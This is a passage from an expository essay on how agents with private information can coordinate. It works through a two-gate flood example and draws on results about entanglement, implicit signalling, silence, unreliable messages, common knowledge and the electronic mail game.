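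Entanglement carries no message. Bob's result is 0 half the time whatever Alice's input is, so he cannot learn from it what she saw. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to use entanglement and define the general condition. A joint policy is *non-signalling* if the probabilities of one group's actions do not depend on what the other agents have observed. Every policy based on shared randomness or entanglement meets this condition, and a policy that violates it requires communication.

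Entanglement therefore cannot help A and B at the gates. The limit of −17q requires only that B is as likely to open in a quiet period as in a surge, which remains true if the agents share entangled particles. Entanglement is useful when success depends on how two agents' answers are correlated, but not when one agent's action must change with what the other saw.

In some games of the first kind, entanglement removes the need for a message. Cleve and colleagues give the example of the Magic Square game, which uses a three-by-three grid of zeros and ones. The referee asks Alice for a whole row or column and Bob for a single cell in it. Alice's numbers must add up to an even number for a row and an odd number for a column, and Bob's number must match hers for that cell. No grid can satisfy all the row and column rules, so players with an ordinary shared plan win at most 17 times out of 18,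 while entangled players win every time.

One bit of communication is at least as powerful as one entangled pair. Toner and Bacon show in *The Communication Cost of Simulating Bell Correlations* that players with shared randomness can exactly reproduce the results of standard measurements on such a pair by communicating one bit.

Entanglement may still have practical uses where messages are too slow. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner (2026), in *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems*, study two routers that assign customers to two servers. Customers arrive in pairs, one at each router, and each router sees only how long its own customer will take to serve. The servers fill their spare time with a background task that goes better in long, uninterrupted stretches. Sending both customers to one server protects the other's background work, but it makes customers wait longer, especially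 when both need a lot of time. The best rule is to split the pair when

c₁x₁x₂ + c₂(x₁ + x₂)

exceeds a threshold, where x₁ and x₂ are the two service times and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the system. Both routers can know this rule, but neither can apply it, because each is missing one of the two numbers. A message between sites 100 kilometres apart can take up to about a millisecond to make the round trip, while the routers may have to decide within tens of microseconds. In the mathematical model, routers that share entanglement can achieve shorter waits for the same amount of background work than any routers that rely on a shared plan alone.

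### Planning for the whole team at once

In the arguments so far, the agents could choose any plan they liked. Decentralised control, the branch of control theory that deals with teams whose members see different things, strengthens this assumption by having a single planner choose everyone's policy. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only what all the controllers know in common. The coordinator chooses a *prescription* for each controller, which is a rule that maps the controller's private information to an action. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) states explicitly that the coordinator sees the common history but not the local observations.

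The coordinator chooses the team's whole policy before anyone sees a private input, just as Dai's copies do for themselves. Agents who predicted each other perfectly could not improve on the coordinator's choice, because the coordinator's options already include any policies they could reach. At the gates, those options are the eight plans in the table above, and the best of them scores 0.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds communication to a model of this kind. All team members have the same goal, and their model of the world is common knowledge. Finding the best policies without communication is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If communication is free, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. Free communication lets the team pool its observations and plan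 like a single agent, so it simplifies the planning as well as supplying the missing facts.

Experiments give some idea of how much shared observations can add to a jointly chosen policy. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, used a standard test problem called Dec-Tiger, in which two agents hear unreliable noises from a tiger behind one of two doors and have to choose a door together. Their algorithm learned the policies for the whole team. The results below are average total rewards, with the reward at each step scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

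| Number of steps | Observations shared one step late | Observations shared at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Removing a delay of one step raised the reward by 17% to 19%. The comparison probably understates the value of communication, since even the team with the delay eventually learned everything. When Liu and colleagues penalized the agents for sharing early, the benefit depended on the size of the penalty. Over four steps, a penalty of 0.1 per item left the team with a net reward of 1.33, hardly more than it received with late sharing, while a penalty of 0.01 left it with 1.54.

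In a second test, on a small grid, immediate sharing raised the reward from 0.14 to 0.48 over four steps but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.15 over ten. Extra information cannot reduce the best achievable score, because agents can always ignore it. The drop must therefore reflect the difficulty of learning a good policy from so much data. The figures from both tests are for the policies the algorithm learned, which may be worse than the best possible ones.

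### Learning a fact over time

The gates give B only a moment to decide. Chandy and Misra (1985) prove in *How processes learn* that, in a system whose parts interact only by sending messages, B could not work out what A saw even with more time, either by long calculation or by watching its own part of the system.

Their model consists of processes, which are running programs. In each event, a process takes a private step, sends a message or receives one. A *computation* is any sequence of events in which each process follows its own program and no message arrives before another process has sent it. The model is asynchronous, meaning it has no clock and no limit on how long a message may take. As in Halpern and Moses's test, a process knows a fact if the fact holds in every computation that looks the same to that process. This definition again assumes that each process fully knows the programs.

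A fact is *local* to A if A always knows whether it is true, as with "A's sensor has registered a surge." For two processes, the theorem is that if a fact local to A is false at one time and B later knows that it is true, a chain of messages must have run from A to B in between. The chain may be a single message or pass through other processes.

To see why, suppose that no such chain exists. We can then delete all of A's events between the two times, along with every event they influenced through messages, and still have a possible computation, because every message received in it still has a sender. B's history is unchanged, since nothing A did in this period reached B. But in the shortened computation A has done nothing since the earlier time, so its sensor has not registered a surge. B cannot tell this computation from the real one, so it does not know that there has been a surge.

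Chandy and Misra also prove that a process can learn a fact local to other processes only by receiving a message, not by sending messages or taking private steps. Running a copy of A's program counts as a private step, however long it takes and however accurate the copy is.

The theorem also shows how many messages it can take to gain such knowledge. In many distributed systems, one process has to detect when a computation spread across the others has finished. Chandy and Misra show that any method of doing this needs, in general, at least as many extra messages as the computation used. The processes may know one another's programs perfectly, but whether a particular process still has work to do is a fact local to that process.

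The result depends on the model's assumptions. Messages are the only link between processes, so one process cannot directly observe what another does. Private events at different processes can occur in any combination, so the model excludes correlations such as a rain gauge at B's gate that tends to rise before A's sensor registers a surge. The theorem also assumes that there are no clocks and that knowledge means certainty. Chandy and Misra say that most of their results do not apply if the model includes time or replaces knowledge with belief. For example, if B had a clock and A's messages always arrived within a minute, B could learn something from a minute of silence.

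## Whether inference, visible actions or silence can replace a message

Few real systems meet all the assumptions of Chandy and Misra's theorem. B might infer from the weather that a surge is coming, see A preparing for one, or take A's silence to mean that one is coming. A capable agent should infer more from such evidence than a weak agent would, so these are the most promising ways to replace a message.

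### How strong a clue must be

Suppose that the rain gauge at B's gate tends to rise before a surge, and that A can read it too. Let r be the probability of a surge once the gauge has risen. If both agents then open, they gain 10 with probability r and lose 20 otherwise, for an average of

10r − 20(1 − r) = 30r − 20

This beats staying shut only if r is greater than 2/3. Before anyone looks at the gauge, the probability of a surge is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, which are 18 times as high. By Bayes' rule, a clue multiplies the odds by its probability in a surge divided by its probability in a quiet period, so the gauge must be more than 18 times as likely to rise in a surge as in a quiet period. If it were ten times as likely, which most people would consider strong evidence, the probability of a surge would reach only 53%, and the agents should stay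 shut.

A's sensor does not lower this threshold. If B opens in a quiet period, the team loses 20 whatever A does.

The same reasoning gives the value of a clue. If the gauge rises in a fraction h of surges and a fraction f of quiet periods, agents who open whenever it rises average

0.1 × 10h − 0.9 × 20f = h − 18f

A gauge that rises in 90% of surges and 1% of quiet periods is worth 0.72 per period, compared with 1 for a perfect message. If it rises in 5% of quiet periods instead, it is worth nothing.

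A clue that only B can see is worth less, because it is a second private observation. A then has to open in every surge without knowing whether B's gauge has risen, and the average falls to 3h − 2 − 18f. The better gauge is worth 0.52 instead of 0.72. A gauge that rises in fewer than two thirds of surges is worth nothing, even if it never gives a false alarm.

Good reasoning can help when there are several clues. Suppose that the gauge rises in 80% of surges and 16% of quiet periods, while the wind turns south in 80% of surges and 20% of quiet periods, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. The first clue is five times more likely in a surge and the second is four times more likely, so neither alone is enough to justify opening. Together they are 20 times more likely, which raises the probability of a surge to 69%. Agents who weigh each clue separately never open, while agents who combine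 them open when both appear and average 0.064, a small gain that requires no message.

### The limit on what reasoning can extract

A result called the *data-processing inequality* limits how far this can go. Let X be the event, Y everything B has observed, and Z anything B works out from Y, with or without random numbers of its own. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the *mutual information* between X and Y, the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

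To prove the inequality, we can divide the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The bar means "given". B produced Z from Y alone, so someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

In the original two-gate example, B's instruments and its copy of A's code are the same in every period, so I(X; Y) is zero. I(X; Z) is therefore also zero, whatever B calculates.

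The amount of information also matters less than whether it can change a decision. The uncertainty about a surge is about 0.47 bits. The gauge that rises in 90% of surges and 5% of quiet periods removes about 0.27 bits on average, more than half. But it is worth nothing to the team, because it never raises the probability of a surge above 2/3, which is too low to change the team's decision.

The strongest argument for inference starts from the fact that the inequality ignores how hard Z is to compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It argues that computation can create usable information for such an observer, although the classical theory implies that processing data never adds any information. If B's disk held A's sensor readings in a cipher, for example, a B fast enough to break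 it could open in every surge, while a slower B would do no better than if the disk were blank.

Halpern and Moses's test assumes that B makes every possible deduction from its data, so by that test the surge on the disk was never private. An observer might regard such a surge as private only because B has not yet been clever enough to find it. A more capable B could deduce more of what its data implies, but it still could not deduce anything the data does not imply.

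B could try to infer what A observed by simulating A's whole environment, including the rain, soil, river and sensor. If B ran an accurate simulation 1,000 times, about 100 runs would contain a surge, but B could not tell which runs matched the real valley.

Even if the present state completely determined the future, B would need to know that state to start the simulation correctly. A measurement of yesterday's rainfall would help, but it is a clue like any other, and B should act on it only if the simulation, given that measurement, produces a probability above 2/3.

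### Seeing the same event

B would not need to infer the surge if it could see the river. Agents that can see the same things, and know that they can, may coordinate on them without a message. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) presents a training method based on this idea. If two agents can see each other and know each other's fields of view, each can work out which objects both can see, and those objects are common knowledge between them. A third agent that can see the other two, but that they cannot see, shares no common knowledge with them.

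A pair of these agents uses a joint policy whose only inputs are the pair's common knowledge and a random seed that both received in advance. Each agent runs the whole policy, gets the same joint action as its partner, and carries out its own part. If the pair has too little common knowledge to choose a joint action well, the policy can instead let each agent choose its own action using everything it observes.

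Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where it outperformed the leading methods of the time. When sensors are noisy, each agent is uncertain about what the group has seen in common. In a simple game, the agents' performance declined gradually as this noise increased.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also observe that agents often have to ignore useful information, because acting on it would make them less predictable to their teammates. A does this when it keeps its own gate shut during a surge.

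A camera that let B see the river would raise the team's average from 0 to 1. A would have to know about the camera, since otherwise it would expect B to stay shut and would stay shut too. But A would not have to send anything, because B would see the same picture of the river even if someone covered A's sensor. The camera works by letting both agents observe the surge, and a gauge that both can read does the same to a lesser degree.

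### Messages in the form of actions

Agents that can't observe the same event may still be able to observe each other's actions. This doesn't help at the gates, because A and B act simultaneously. B can't learn about the current surge from A's earlier actions either, if surges are independent and A sees each one only as it comes. If an agent could see surges further ahead, its earlier actions could signal them to the other.

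*Optimal use of communication resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) studies repeated games in which one player knows more than the other and can pass on information by giving up some payoff. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes the best-known example. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly. Before each toss, Alice and Bob simultaneously guess the result, and they win the round if both are right. After each round, they see the coin and each other's guesses. They can agree on a plan before the game, but then only Alice learns the entire sequence of tosses in advance. After that, they can communicate only through their guesses.

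If Alice guesses correctly every time, Bob learns nothing about future tosses, and they win half the rounds. They do better if Alice risks a wrong guess in some rounds to tell Bob about a later toss. For example, in odd-numbered rounds she can guess the result of the next toss instead of the present one. Bob copies her guess in the following round, so they win every even-numbered round. They also win a quarter of the odd-numbered rounds by luck, for an overall success rate of 5/8.

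A better code divides the game into blocks of three rounds:

1. Before each block, Alice's last signal has told Bob which result will be more common in it. Bob guesses that result three times.
2. In three quarters of blocks, the tosses split two to one, so Bob is bound to be wrong once. Alice knows when. That round is lost anyway, so she uses her guess in it to signal the more common result of the next block.
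3. In the other quarter of blocks, all three tosses are the same. Alice guesses correctly twice and uses the third round for her signal, which happens to be the right guess half the time.

Bob can pick out the signal because he sees the coin after every toss. The pair wins two rounds out of three in the first kind of block and 2.5 out of three in the second, for an overall win rate of 17/24, or about 71%.

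Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give a general condition for what such codes can achieve:

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

In this formula, X is the coin, A and B are Alice's and Bob's guesses, and H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. The left side is how uncertain Alice's guess remains to someone who knows the coin and Bob's guess, which limits how much she can signal. The right side is how much Bob's guesses depend on the coin. Wittur (2018) explains in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* that the less informed player cannot use more information than the better informed one sends.

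We can find the best possible success rate, w, by rewriting the condition as H(X, A | B) ≥ H(X), where H(X) is 1 bit for a fair coin. Once Bob has made his guess, there are four possible combinations of the coin and Alice's guess. One of them wins, with probability w. The entropy is highest if the other three are equally likely, so w must satisfy

H(w) + (1 − w) log₂ 3 ≥ 1

where H(w) is the uncertainty about an event of probability w. The largest solution is about 0.8107, at which the two terms are 0.70 and 0.30. Finch gives the same figure, although Cuff and Zhao print it as 0.82. With long enough blocks, Alice and Bob can get as close to this limit as they like.

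At the limit, each of the three losing combinations occurs in about 6.3% of rounds. Alice guesses wrong in two of them, so she deliberately guesses wrong in about one round in eight. Cuff and Zhao also prove that the limit stays the same if Bob never sees the coin, though he and Alice then need a different code.

People find it hard to invent such codes during play. García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González (2013), in *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information*, had 180 students play a 55-round version in pairs. The third of the pairs who could not talk won 26.2 rounds on average, slightly fewer than the 27.5 expected if the informed player was always right and the partner stuck to one guess. The other pairs could chat for three minutes before the informed player saw the sequence, and they won 31.9. The theoretical limit for a long game corresponds to about 45 of 55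 rounds.

The chat ended before the informed player knew anything about the coin, so the pairs could use the chat only to agree on a signaling code. Most chose a simple one. In one session, only two of 30 pairs planned to use deliberate mistakes as signals. Copies of one program could skip the chat, since each could read the signaling code in the other's source, but Alice would still have to make the mistakes to signal what she knew about the coin.

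How much the players lose this way depends on the game. Alice and Bob lose at most one round to a wrong guess, while A and B lose 20 when only one of them opens a gate. Even if A could foresee every future surge and B could see A's earlier actions, Cuff and Zhao's condition would allow an average payoff of at most about 0.035 per period, compared with 1 for a free and reliable message. A can signal only rarely without losing too much, so B misses most surges.

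Actions may still be the best available medium for agents that cannot carry a transmitter. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) gives the example of medical nano-robots, which are too small for radio. It analyses a controller whose actions change the state of a system that other agents can observe, and calculates how much reward the controller must give up to send information at a given rate. As in the coin game, this gives an upper limit on the rate but not a practical code.

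If someone hid the sequence from Alice, her guesses would change, and Bob would see different guesses. Her guesses therefore carry information to Bob, even though each is also a move in the game. Cuff and Zhao point out that bridge players use bids in the same way. A player may open with a bid of one club to signal that they have no dominant suit, even if they don't want to play the hand in clubs.

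### Silence and vetoes

Programs that exchange messages often use *timeouts*. If a reply doesn't arrive within a set time, the waiting program treats this as a sign that something has failed. Leslie Lamport's 1984 paper *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* showed that, under the assumptions behind timeouts, programs with synchronised clocks can infer much more than failure.

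The method requires known limits on how long a message can take and how far apart the two clocks can be. At an agreed time, the sender either sends a message or does nothing. The receiver waits until its own clock shows the agreed time plus both limits. If nothing has arrived by then, it acts as if it had received a "null" message. Lamport notes that programs whose clocks count nanoseconds could send each other a billion messages a second this way, as long as nearly all of them were null.

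Silence may mean only that the sender has failed. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, consider a sender that must report whenever some condition is false. If neither the sender nor the link can fail, silence proves that the condition is true. If the sender can fail, silence proves only that the condition is true or the sender has failed. If at most f senders can fail and f + 1 of them have the same duty to report, silence from all of them again proves that the condition is true, because at least one of them must be working. Goren and Moses call such a group a *silent choir*.

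Silence can save a lot of time and messages. In one standard problem, computers that share a database must all commit to a change or all abandon it, and they may commit only if all vote yes. When every vote is yes and nothing fails, they need at least n + f − 1 messages to decide, where n is the number of computers and f is the maximum number that may crash. An earlier method achieved this minimum but took n + 2f rounds. Goren and Moses designed one that achieves it in three rounds by making more use of silence. For 100 computers and up to ten crashes, both methods use 109 messages, but the earlier one takes 120 rounds.

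A silent choir is necessary for inference from silence when senders can crash, but it is not always sufficient. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) points out that the intended receiver may fail to learn the fact even when no failures occur.

At the gates, suppose that A can send messages to B and that the agents reverse their default. B opens at noon unless a veto arrives. A sends a veto in every quiet period, and in every surge it opens its own gate at noon and sends nothing. In a surge, both gates always open. In a quiet period, both stay shut unless the veto gets lost, in which case B opens alone. If 5% of messages get lost, the average is

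0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.1

With the same losses, a message that A sends only in a surge yields an average of 0.85.

| | A sends a message in a surge | A sends a veto in a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| What B does if it hears nothing | Stays shut | Opens |
| Share of periods in which A sends something | 10% | 90% |
| Average if no messages get lost | 1 | 1 |
| Average if 5% get lost | 0.85 | 0.1 |
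| Average if all get lost | −2 | −17 |

A lost veto lowers the team's payoff by 20, while a lost surge message lowers it by 30, because the team loses 20 instead of gaining 10. The veto still does worse here because there are nine quiet periods for every surge, so it has nine times as many chances to get lost. If surges came in more than 40% of periods, the veto would be the better choice. Goren and Moses describe this use of silence as shifting the cost of communication from one situation to another.

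B can treat silence as evidence, just as it does a rise in the rain gauge. Under the veto rule, B always hears nothing in a surge, and with a 5% loss rate it also hears nothing in one quiet period out of 20. Silence is therefore 20 times as likely in a surge as in a quiet period, just above the threshold of 18 for opening the gate. If more than one in 18 vetoes (about 5.6%) were lost, B should ignore the silence and keep its gate shut.

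The agents also need clocks that agree and a limit on how long a veto can take to arrive. Without that limit, B could not tell at noon whether A had sent one. B can learn something from silence only if it would have received a message in other circumstances. In the original two-gate example, B never receives a message in any circumstances, so it learns nothing from silence.

Mutual transparency helps B interpret silence, because B can read in A's code that A would send a veto in a quiet period, so silence means that a surge is coming. But B's input at noon still depends on what A saw. If someone covered A's sensor, A could not tell when to send a veto, and silence would no longer mean that a surge was coming. The veto is therefore a channel, like Alice's guesses, even in periods when A sends nothing. Only the gauge and the camera let B learn of the surge without such a channel, because they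 give B its own evidence.

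## How reliable the channel has to be

How reliable the channel between A and B has to be depends on their goal. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who insist on never attacking alone need a guarantee that their messages will arrive. A messenger who gets through 999 times in 1,000 is no more use to them than no messenger at all. Morris and Shin show that for generals who want the best result on average, such a messenger is almost as good as a perfect one.

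### Why perfect coordination needs a guarantee

Halpern and Moses assume that any message may get lost, and that a general who hears nothing can never rule out that all of his messages have failed. They also require that neither general ever attacks alone, and that neither attacks if no message gets through. Under these conditions, no protocol ever leads to an attack. The proof works by removing the last message delivered:

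1. Suppose that a protocol leads both generals to attack on a night when the messengers deliver k messages, where k is at least one.
2. The sender of the last message delivered hears nothing afterwards, so he cannot tell whether it arrived.
3. Imagine a second night that is identical except that this message and any later ones get lost. The sender sees exactly what he saw on the first night, so he attacks again.
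4. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the intended recipient also attacks, even though he did not get the message.
5. Both generals therefore attack after at most k − 1 deliveries. Repeating the argument eventually produces a night when they attack after no deliveries at all, which the conditions forbid.

Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even the weaker goal that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack.

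The result can be explained in terms of common knowledge. The generals have common knowledge of the attack if both know of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Under any correct protocol, they would have this common knowledge whenever they attacked. But each delivered message adds at most one layer to what they know. After the first message, the second general knows the plan, and after the reply, the first general knows that the second knows it. No finite number of messages can therefore produce common knowledge.

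When messages might not arrive, sending them cannot create any common knowledge that would not have arisen anyway. A shared clock still can, because at five o'clock everyone who can see it has common knowledge that it is five. Generals who had agreed to attack at five whatever happened could therefore attack together without sending any messages, which is why the theorem has to rule out attacking by default.

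This condition is reasonable for agents that must act only on a trigger. At the gates, the equivalent default is to open in every period, which averages −17. If B must never open in a quiet period, it cannot open after hearing nothing, because a veto might have been lost.

The theorem already assumes mutual transparency, so adding it does not help the generals. Halpern and Moses, like Chandy and Misra, consider only what can happen when everyone follows the given rules, so each general knows the other's rule completely. In step 3, the sender knows what the recipient will do if the message arrives and what he will do if it doesn't, but not whether it arrived. The message's arrival is the recipient's private observation. If he sends a confirmation, its arrival is the original sender's private observation.

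Halpern and Moses consider only rules without randomness. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study what agents can achieve if they may roll dice and accept a small risk of acting alone. An adversary chooses which messages to destroy but cannot see the dice. The paper analyses an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch in which the agents exchange messages for R rounds. One agent rolls an R-sided die at the start and includes the result in its messages. Each agent tracks its *information level*, roughly how many layers of "A knows that B knows" it has reached. At the end, an agent acts if it knows that everyone is ready and its level is at least the number on the die. The agents' levels never differ by more than one, so the agents can disagree about whether to act only if the die shows one particular number, which has a probability of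 1/R.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can do better. If A and B used this one for 100 rounds before each decision, the chance that only one gate opened in a surge would be at most 1%, whatever the adversary did. Their average would be at least −0.02, and it would be 1 if every message arrived. However, the risk falls slowly because the adversary is so strong, and halving it takes twice as many rounds.

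### When a message is certain to arrive but its timing is not

Halpern and Moses found that agents can fail to reach common knowledge even if no message is lost. Suppose that each message arrives either at once or after one second, and that the agents have no shared clock. One second after sending a message, A knows that B has it. But B may have received it only just then, and for all B knows it arrived instantly, so B has to wait another second to be sure that A knows. Each further layer of knowledge takes more time, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers. Real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, agents in such systems can never gain new common knowledge. If the agents do share a clock and the message states when it was sent, its content becomes common knowledge one second after the stated time.

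Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, respond that the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict because it requires everyone to reach it at the same instant. They instead tie each agent's knowledge to an event, such as sending or receiving a message. When A sends the message, A knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew the content when sending it, and so on. In their example, a carrier pigeon that always arrives takes between seven and eight hours to fly from one city to another. By their definition, the sender at departure and the recipient at arrival have common knowledge of the note, although these events happen hours apart.

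Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message creates common knowledge of its content, in their sense, if and only if sending and receiving *co-occur*. Two events co-occur if, in every possible history, either both happen, though not necessarily at the same time, or neither does.

Agents can act on this kind of knowledge. In one of Gonczarowski and Moses's games, the first general must commit to an attack by period 49, and the second has until period 99. Her message takes at least 50 periods to reach him, so he still knows nothing when she commits. They attack successfully whenever conditions are right, because she is certain that he will hear in time. Gonczarowski and Moses also prove that in a family of such games, if a failed attack carries an infinite penalty, the best plan is to attack exactly when the generals have common knowledge of the relevant facts in the new sense.

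Gonczarowski and Moses's definition handles delayed messages but not lost ones. If a message can be lost, A may send it without B ever receiving it, so sending and receiving no longer co-occur. They acknowledge this limit and recommend probabilistic concepts for such cases. Agents who can never accept one of them acting alone therefore still need guaranteed delivery, but they don't need to know exactly when the message will arrive.

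### What an unreliable message is worth

Halpern and Moses suggest that real generals could accept less than certainty. They note that if messages are lost at random, a protocol can ensure that when one general attacks, the other very probably does too. Morris and Shin find the rule that gives the generals the best average payoff when messages rarely get lost. The first general attacks whenever he learns that the enemy is unprepared, without waiting for a reply, and the second attacks if he receives the message. If the loss rate is ε, they attack together with probability 1 − ε when the enemy is unprepared.

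At the gates, A opens in every surge, and B opens if A's message arrives. The team gains 10 with probability 1 − ε and loses 20 with probability ε, so its average per period is

0.1 × [10(1 − ε) − 20ε] = 0.1 × (10 − 30ε) = 1 − 3ε

At a loss rate of 5%, this gives the 0.85 already calculated for a message that A sends only in a surge. The message is worth nothing at a loss rate of one third, and above that the agents should keep both gates shut. If A can send several copies that get lost independently, the relevant figure is the chance of losing all of them, and even a poor channel can be valuable:

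| Chance of losing each message | Average with one copy | With two copies | With five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One third | 0 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

The rate of message loss that agents can tolerate depends on the stakes. If a failed joint action does M times as much harm as a successful one does good, acting on a single message is worthwhile only if ε is less than 1/(M + 1). M is 2 at the gates, which gives the limit of one third. If M were 1,000, the limit would be about 0.1%, and a channel that loses 5% of messages would need three copies to meet it. If M were a million, it would need five. Extra copies can therefore make up for any finite harm, but not for infinite harm, which Halpern and Moses in effect assume when they forbid lone attacks altogether.

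Morris and Shin give two reasons why computer scientists might still want the stricter standard. Designers often care about a system's worst possible performance rather than its average, and they often cannot work out which protocol is best on average.

The figures for several copies assume that losses are independent, but a storm that cuts the line would destroy every copy. If the line is down in 1% of surges, the team's average cannot exceed 0.97 however many copies A sends. In larger groups, though, correlated losses can help. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, show that players may be able to coordinate if the arrivals of their messages are correlated strongly enough. If A has to alert the operators of two other gates and each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, both operators get their messages 90.25% of the time when losses are independent,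 and 95% of the time when the messages always arrive or get lost together.

A message can also arrive but be misunderstood. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents built on language models write to each other in ordinary language, so a system can only count on getting roughly the expected kind of message, most of the time. If B misreads one warning in 20, the effect on the gates is the same as if the network had lost one in 20.

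Having A wait for B's confirmation before opening lowers the team's average from 0.85 to about 0.81 at a 5% loss rate. A joint opening now requires two messages to arrive instead of one. Waiting keeps A from opening alone, but if B's confirmation is lost, A stays shut and B opens alone.

### The electronic mail game

So far, A and B have shared a single payoff and followed the rule that was best for both. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how badly coordination can fail when each player pursues its own payoff. Two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. If that game calls for joint action, the informed player's computer sends a message to the other player's computer. The computers then confirm each message, including confirmations, until one is lost.

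Morris and Shin retell this as a version of the coordinated attack, which is easy to adapt to the gates. Suppose that A and B now have separate payoffs. An agent gets 10 if both open in a surge, loses 20 if it opens alone or in a quiet period, and gets 0 if it stays shut. The link confirms messages automatically and loses 5% of them. With these payoffs, an agent should open in a surge only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to open.

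1. If B receives no message, the probability of a quiet period is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 99.4%, so B stays shut.
2. Suppose that A sees a surge but gets no confirmation. Either its message got lost, which has a probability of 5%, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 95% × 5%, or 4.75%. A therefore thinks it 51% likely that its message got lost and that B will stay shut. Opening would cost A 5.4 on average, so A stays shut.
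3. Suppose that B receives the message and confirms it but hears nothing more. B knows there is a surge. But by the same calculation, it is 51% likely that A never got the confirmation, in which case A will stay shut. So B stays shut too.
4. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. Whichever agent is waiting for a reply thinks it more likely than not that its own last message got lost, so neither agent ever opens.

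The link sends an average of 20 messages before it loses one. In a typical surge, A knows that B knows that A knows, through many layers, that a surge is coming, yet both gates stay shut. Making the link more reliable does not help. If each message has a probability ε of being lost, a sender that gets no reply estimates the probability that its own message was lost at 1/(2 − ε), which falls towards 50% as ε approaches zero but never goes below it.

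### Why one unconfirmed message works better

Morris and Shin show that the agents can avoid this problem by turning off the confirmations. If A sends one message and expects no reply, A can be 95% confident that B has received it. Opening then gains A an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 in a surge. When B receives the message, it knows that there is a surge and that A will open, so B opens too. Neither agent would gain by deviating, and both gates open in 95% of surges.

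The confirmations do harm because their absence is informative. Until a confirmation is due, A is 95% sure that its message arrived. If none comes, its confidence drops to 49%, which is too low to justify opening. This happens in only about one surge in ten. But whenever B confirms the message and hears nothing more, it has to suspect that A did not receive the confirmation, and the unravelling spreads from there.

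*Common p-belief* makes the difference precise. An event is common p-belief when all the agents give it a probability of at least p, all are at least that confident that everyone does so, and so on without end. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a test that does not require checking infinitely many layers. It is enough to find an event E such that, whenever E happens, both agents give E a probability of at least p and give the trigger a probability of at least p.

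With a single message, E can be the event that A sent the message and B received it. When this happens, both agents are certain of the surge. B is certain of E, and A gives E a probability of 95%, so the surge is common 0.95-belief, well above the two thirds that the agents need. With automatic confirmations, no suitable event exists for any p of one half or more, because the agent waiting for a reply always thinks its last message probably got lost.

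Morris and Shin describe a general result behind this example. Suppose a game has finitely many players and actions, and each player would do strictly worse by deviating from some plan if the payoffs were common knowledge. Then the plan still works if the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below one. Morris also shows that a long chain of confident beliefs of the form "A believes that B believes that A believes" is not enough, because such a chain can hold almost all the time for an event that is never common p-belief.

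A channel's effect therefore depends on both how often it fails and what agents believe about it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports that language models able to see only some of one another's messages cooperated almost perfectly when they were not told about the restriction, but less when they knew about it. However, messages in such games mainly help agents settle on a shared option, and agents who already favour cooperation may manage without them. B, by contrast, could not open at the right time if it lost A's message without realising it.

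How often real agents face this problem is less clear. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, found that if messages are voluntary and costly, there is an equilibrium in which the informed player sends just one message and the players coordinate whenever it arrives, and another in which they ignore messages. However, *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's result holds with more realistic timing and in some cases with more than two players, and that it may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

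Some agents also cannot choose how they get their information. Morris and Shin cite the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who found the same unravelling when two players each receive a slightly noisy reading of the payoffs. Two gates with separate, imperfect sensors could therefore have a similar problem without exchanging any messages.

### Coordinating on a point along a scale

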